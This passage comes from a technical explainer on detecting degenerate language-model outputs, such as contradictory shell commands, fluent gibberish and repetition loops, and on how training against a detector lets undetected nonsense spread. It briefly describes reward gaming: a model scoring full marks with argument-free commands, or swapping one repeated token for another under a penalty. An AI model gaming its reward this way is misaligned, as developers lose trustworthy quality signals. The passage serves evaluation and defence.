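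The list would catch `ls -t -S`. It would also raise a false alarm when a user types `-S` to override an alias, so the detector should check the command as the model wrote it, before the shell expands aliases. Lists of flags can't detect contradictions between values, as in `find . -name "*.txt" -name "*.pdf"`, because `find . -name "a*" -name "*.txt"` also uses `-name` twice and makes sense.

To find steps that cancel each other, the detector can compare the system's state before and after the command runs. Ragsdale and Boppana's program already records changes to files and settings, and resets the virtual machine after every run. For `mkdir out; rmdir out`, the folder's contents would be the same before and after. This is suspicious if the request was to create something, but many good commands also change nothing. For example, `ls` only prints a list, and `mkdir -p out` does nothing if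 the folder already exists.

A more precise version takes a snapshot after every step of the command. It flags the command if the system changes and then returns to an earlier state with nothing printed in between. This catches `mkdir out; rmdir out` but not `cd /etc; ls; cd -`, which prints a list before returning. The check has to ignore timestamps, because creating and removing a folder changes the modification time of the folder that contained it. It would still raise a false alarm when a command creates and removes a folder to test whether the user has permission to do so.

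No known published test measures how well either method finds contradictory commands. The closest evidence covers only components such as the option tables, and it gives little indication of how often such a detector would be wrong.

### Detecting confident gibberish

One possible way to detect degenerate outputs is to measure their perplexity under a model that neither trained on the text nor helped generate it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model even when it is nonsense, but may have high perplexity under an unrelated one.

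de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025), in *Are These Even Words?*, tested this idea on speech. They had a speech generator produce clear-sounding talk without any words to follow, which resulted in gibberish. They compared it with recordings of TED talks. Two programs that predict how listeners would rate the quality of speech could not distinguish the gibberish from the talks. One of the best methods was to transcribe the audio automatically and measure the transcript's perplexity under GPT-2. Another was TWIST, a speech model that began as a text model. But a third perplexity score, SpeechLMScore, failed, so the choice of model matters.

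In a second test, ten people transcribed 125 clips generated from silent videos of people talking. Perplexity tended to be higher for clips where they made more errors, with a correlation of 0.59 for the transcript method. The correlation between errors and scores from DistillMOS, one of the quality predictors, was only 0.01. With a more capable transcription program, the correlation for the transcript method fell from 0.59 to 0.50. De Oliveira and colleagues think this program turned garbled sounds into coherent text. A developer who uses perplexity as a detector should therefore not correct or tidy the text first.

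The gibberish in the experiment was made of sounds that don't form words. Confident gibberish uses real words in grammatical sentences, so its perplexity is probably much closer to that of good prose. Checking for high perplexity would typically also flag valid text that contains rare names, other languages or terse notation, such as the `awk` command that selects matching lines. It misses loops because each repetition is easy to predict.

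Compression detects loops much better. Programs that compress files replace a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, give the cost for a common method. A repeat that is *L* tokens long and starts *D* tokens after the original takes

log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits

while a new token from a vocabulary of *A* tokens takes log₂ A + 1 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a new phrase of 20 tokens takes about 360 bits, and an immediate repeat of it takes fewer than 10. A text that compresses to a small fraction of its size is therefore likely to contain a loop. The false alarms are texts that repeat for good reason, including tables, logs and song lyrics. Ginart and colleagues mention a request to write the letter "a" 100 times.

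They used compression to prevent loops during sampling, but counted the remaining loops with a GPT-4o judge and a search for any string that occurred at least 20 times. Their results therefore don't show how accurate the compression ratio would be as a detector. It would miss the sentence about temporal gradients, which compresses about as well as any other sentence of its length.

The most direct approach is to ask questions that a reader should be able to answer from the text. For an explanation of `ls -t`, one question could be whether a file changed today is listed before or after one changed last week. The developer writes the questions from the request, without looking at the output. A person or an unrelated language model then answers them using the text.

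A reader who already knows the subject can answer the questions without the text, so the test needs a control. If a reader gets seven out of ten questions right both with and without the text, the text has contributed nothing. The questions can also be about an invented utility that no reader knows, but then the model needs a manual page for it too.

This test also gives false alarms. A good explanation may not answer the questions, and a beginner may fail to understand an expert text. Clear but false statements also lead to wrong answers. The developer can tell them from gibberish by comparing the readers' answers, because a false explanation leads several readers to the same wrong answer, while gibberish leaves them guessing. The questions take time to write, so the test suits a few hundred outputs better than a whole training set.

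### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are degenerate, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but also raises an alarm for 5 percent of the good outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the results would be as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 degenerate outputs | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 good outputs | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28 percent. Good outputs are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, about 66 percent of the alarms would be right. With the grammars from manual pages, which rejected roughly 13 percent of the real commands in the test, 13 percent of the alarms would be right.

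The share of alarms is therefore a poor estimate of the share of nonsense. Here the detector responds to 6.8 percent of outputs, more than three times the true share. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.068 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or 2 percent. But when nonsense is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the developer wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 6 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.9 percent. The developer can measure these rates on the labelled sample in the catalogue, which should include enough good outputs to measure false alarms precisely.

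A second detector can check the first detector's alarms. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will confirm about 180 of the 190 correct alarms and 25 of the 490 false ones, so 88 percent of the confirmed alarms will be right. But two detectors that rely on the same manual pages will often make the same mistakes.

The original detector is more useful as a filter than you would expect from the 28 percent. Removing every output it flags would reduce the share of nonsense from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, but would also remove 5 percent of the good outputs. That loss does more harm if the false alarms are concentrated. For example, a detector that flags every `head -8` would remove that form from the training data, and the next model might stop using it.

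### When the score and an outside check diverge

Detectors look for kinds of nonsense that someone has already described. A more general warning sign is a training score that rises while results on an outside check level off or fall. An outside check uses evidence of quality that comes from neither the model nor its training score, such as a human reader's verdict or a set of verified answers.

In the earlier selection example, the average score kept rising after round 1 while sensible answers became rarer. A developer who had people read 100 random outputs per round would probably have noticed the decline by round 5, when the share of sensible answers had fallen by 7 percentage points and the standard error of the difference was about 3 points. The readers would only have had to judge whether each answer served its purpose, without knowing what kind of nonsense to expect.

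EvoMap allows this comparison at a single point in time. About 75 percent of the published items got the 25 points needed for promotion, but agents never downloaded 98 percent of items. Ye and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the quality filter may be flawed. Items may also have gone unused because many dealt with very specific tasks and because, according to users' complaints, the central server was often unavailable. The score did have some value, since winning entries in paid tasks had a slightly higher median score than the rest (38.7 against 35.5). Because the data are a snapshot, they can't show whether the score and actual use diverged over time, as reward and accuracy did in the long training runs with self-grading.

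A stall in the check is harder to interpret than a fall, because the check has little room to rise when 98 percent of answers are already sensible. A fall can also have a harmless cause, for instance if the check covers tasks that the training was not meant to improve. In either case, the developer should read some of the outputs that gained most in score, because any high-scoring nonsense is likely to be among them.

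The score and the check can also rise together while nonsense spreads if both have the same weakness, as two language models from the same family might. The check can miss rare nonsense too, because a fault in 1 percent of outputs lowers its result by at most 1 percentage point, which is less than the sampling error in most checks. The catalogue is better at finding such faults.

### Using a detector in training

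Adding a good detector to the filter or the reward can remove a lot of nonsense, but the detector then stops being an independent check. Training favours outputs that pass it, including nonsense it misses, so a low alarm rate no longer shows that the outputs are good.

In the selection example, nonsense started at 1 percent and became more common than sensible answers in round 11. Suppose the developer adds a detector that removes 95 percent of the original nonsense but always misses one form, which makes up the other 5 percent. That form starts at 0.05 percent, keeps its advantage of 1.5 per round and overtakes the sensible answers in round 19, eight rounds later. By then the detector finds almost nothing. If it instead missed a random 5 percent of all nonsense, the nonsense would die out, because no form would escape for long. The developer therefore needs to know which cases a detector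 misses as well as how many.

Ginart and colleagues describe a similar effect during sampling. The frequency penalty, a common remedy for loops, makes a token less probable each time it appears. In long answers, the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then began to repeat another. No training took place here, but a reward that penalised specific symptoms could teach a model to replace them with others. Dingeto's attempt to reward grounded claims failed in a similar way.

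Ragsdale and Boppana avoided the problem by using their score only to select from commands that a fixed generator had already produced. The generator didn't learn from the score, so it couldn't adapt to it. A model trained to maximise the score could do so easily by producing commands without any arguments, which automatically get the full score of 1.

A developer who wants to train against a detector can keep a second one, built on different principles, out of training. For flag spam, the reward could use the count of surplus flags, and people could read a fresh sample of outputs from every generation. The readers' labels must also stay out of the reward. Even using them to choose the best of 20 saved versions of the model slightly favours versions that the readers happened to overrate, so the final estimate of quality should come from outputs not used in that choice.
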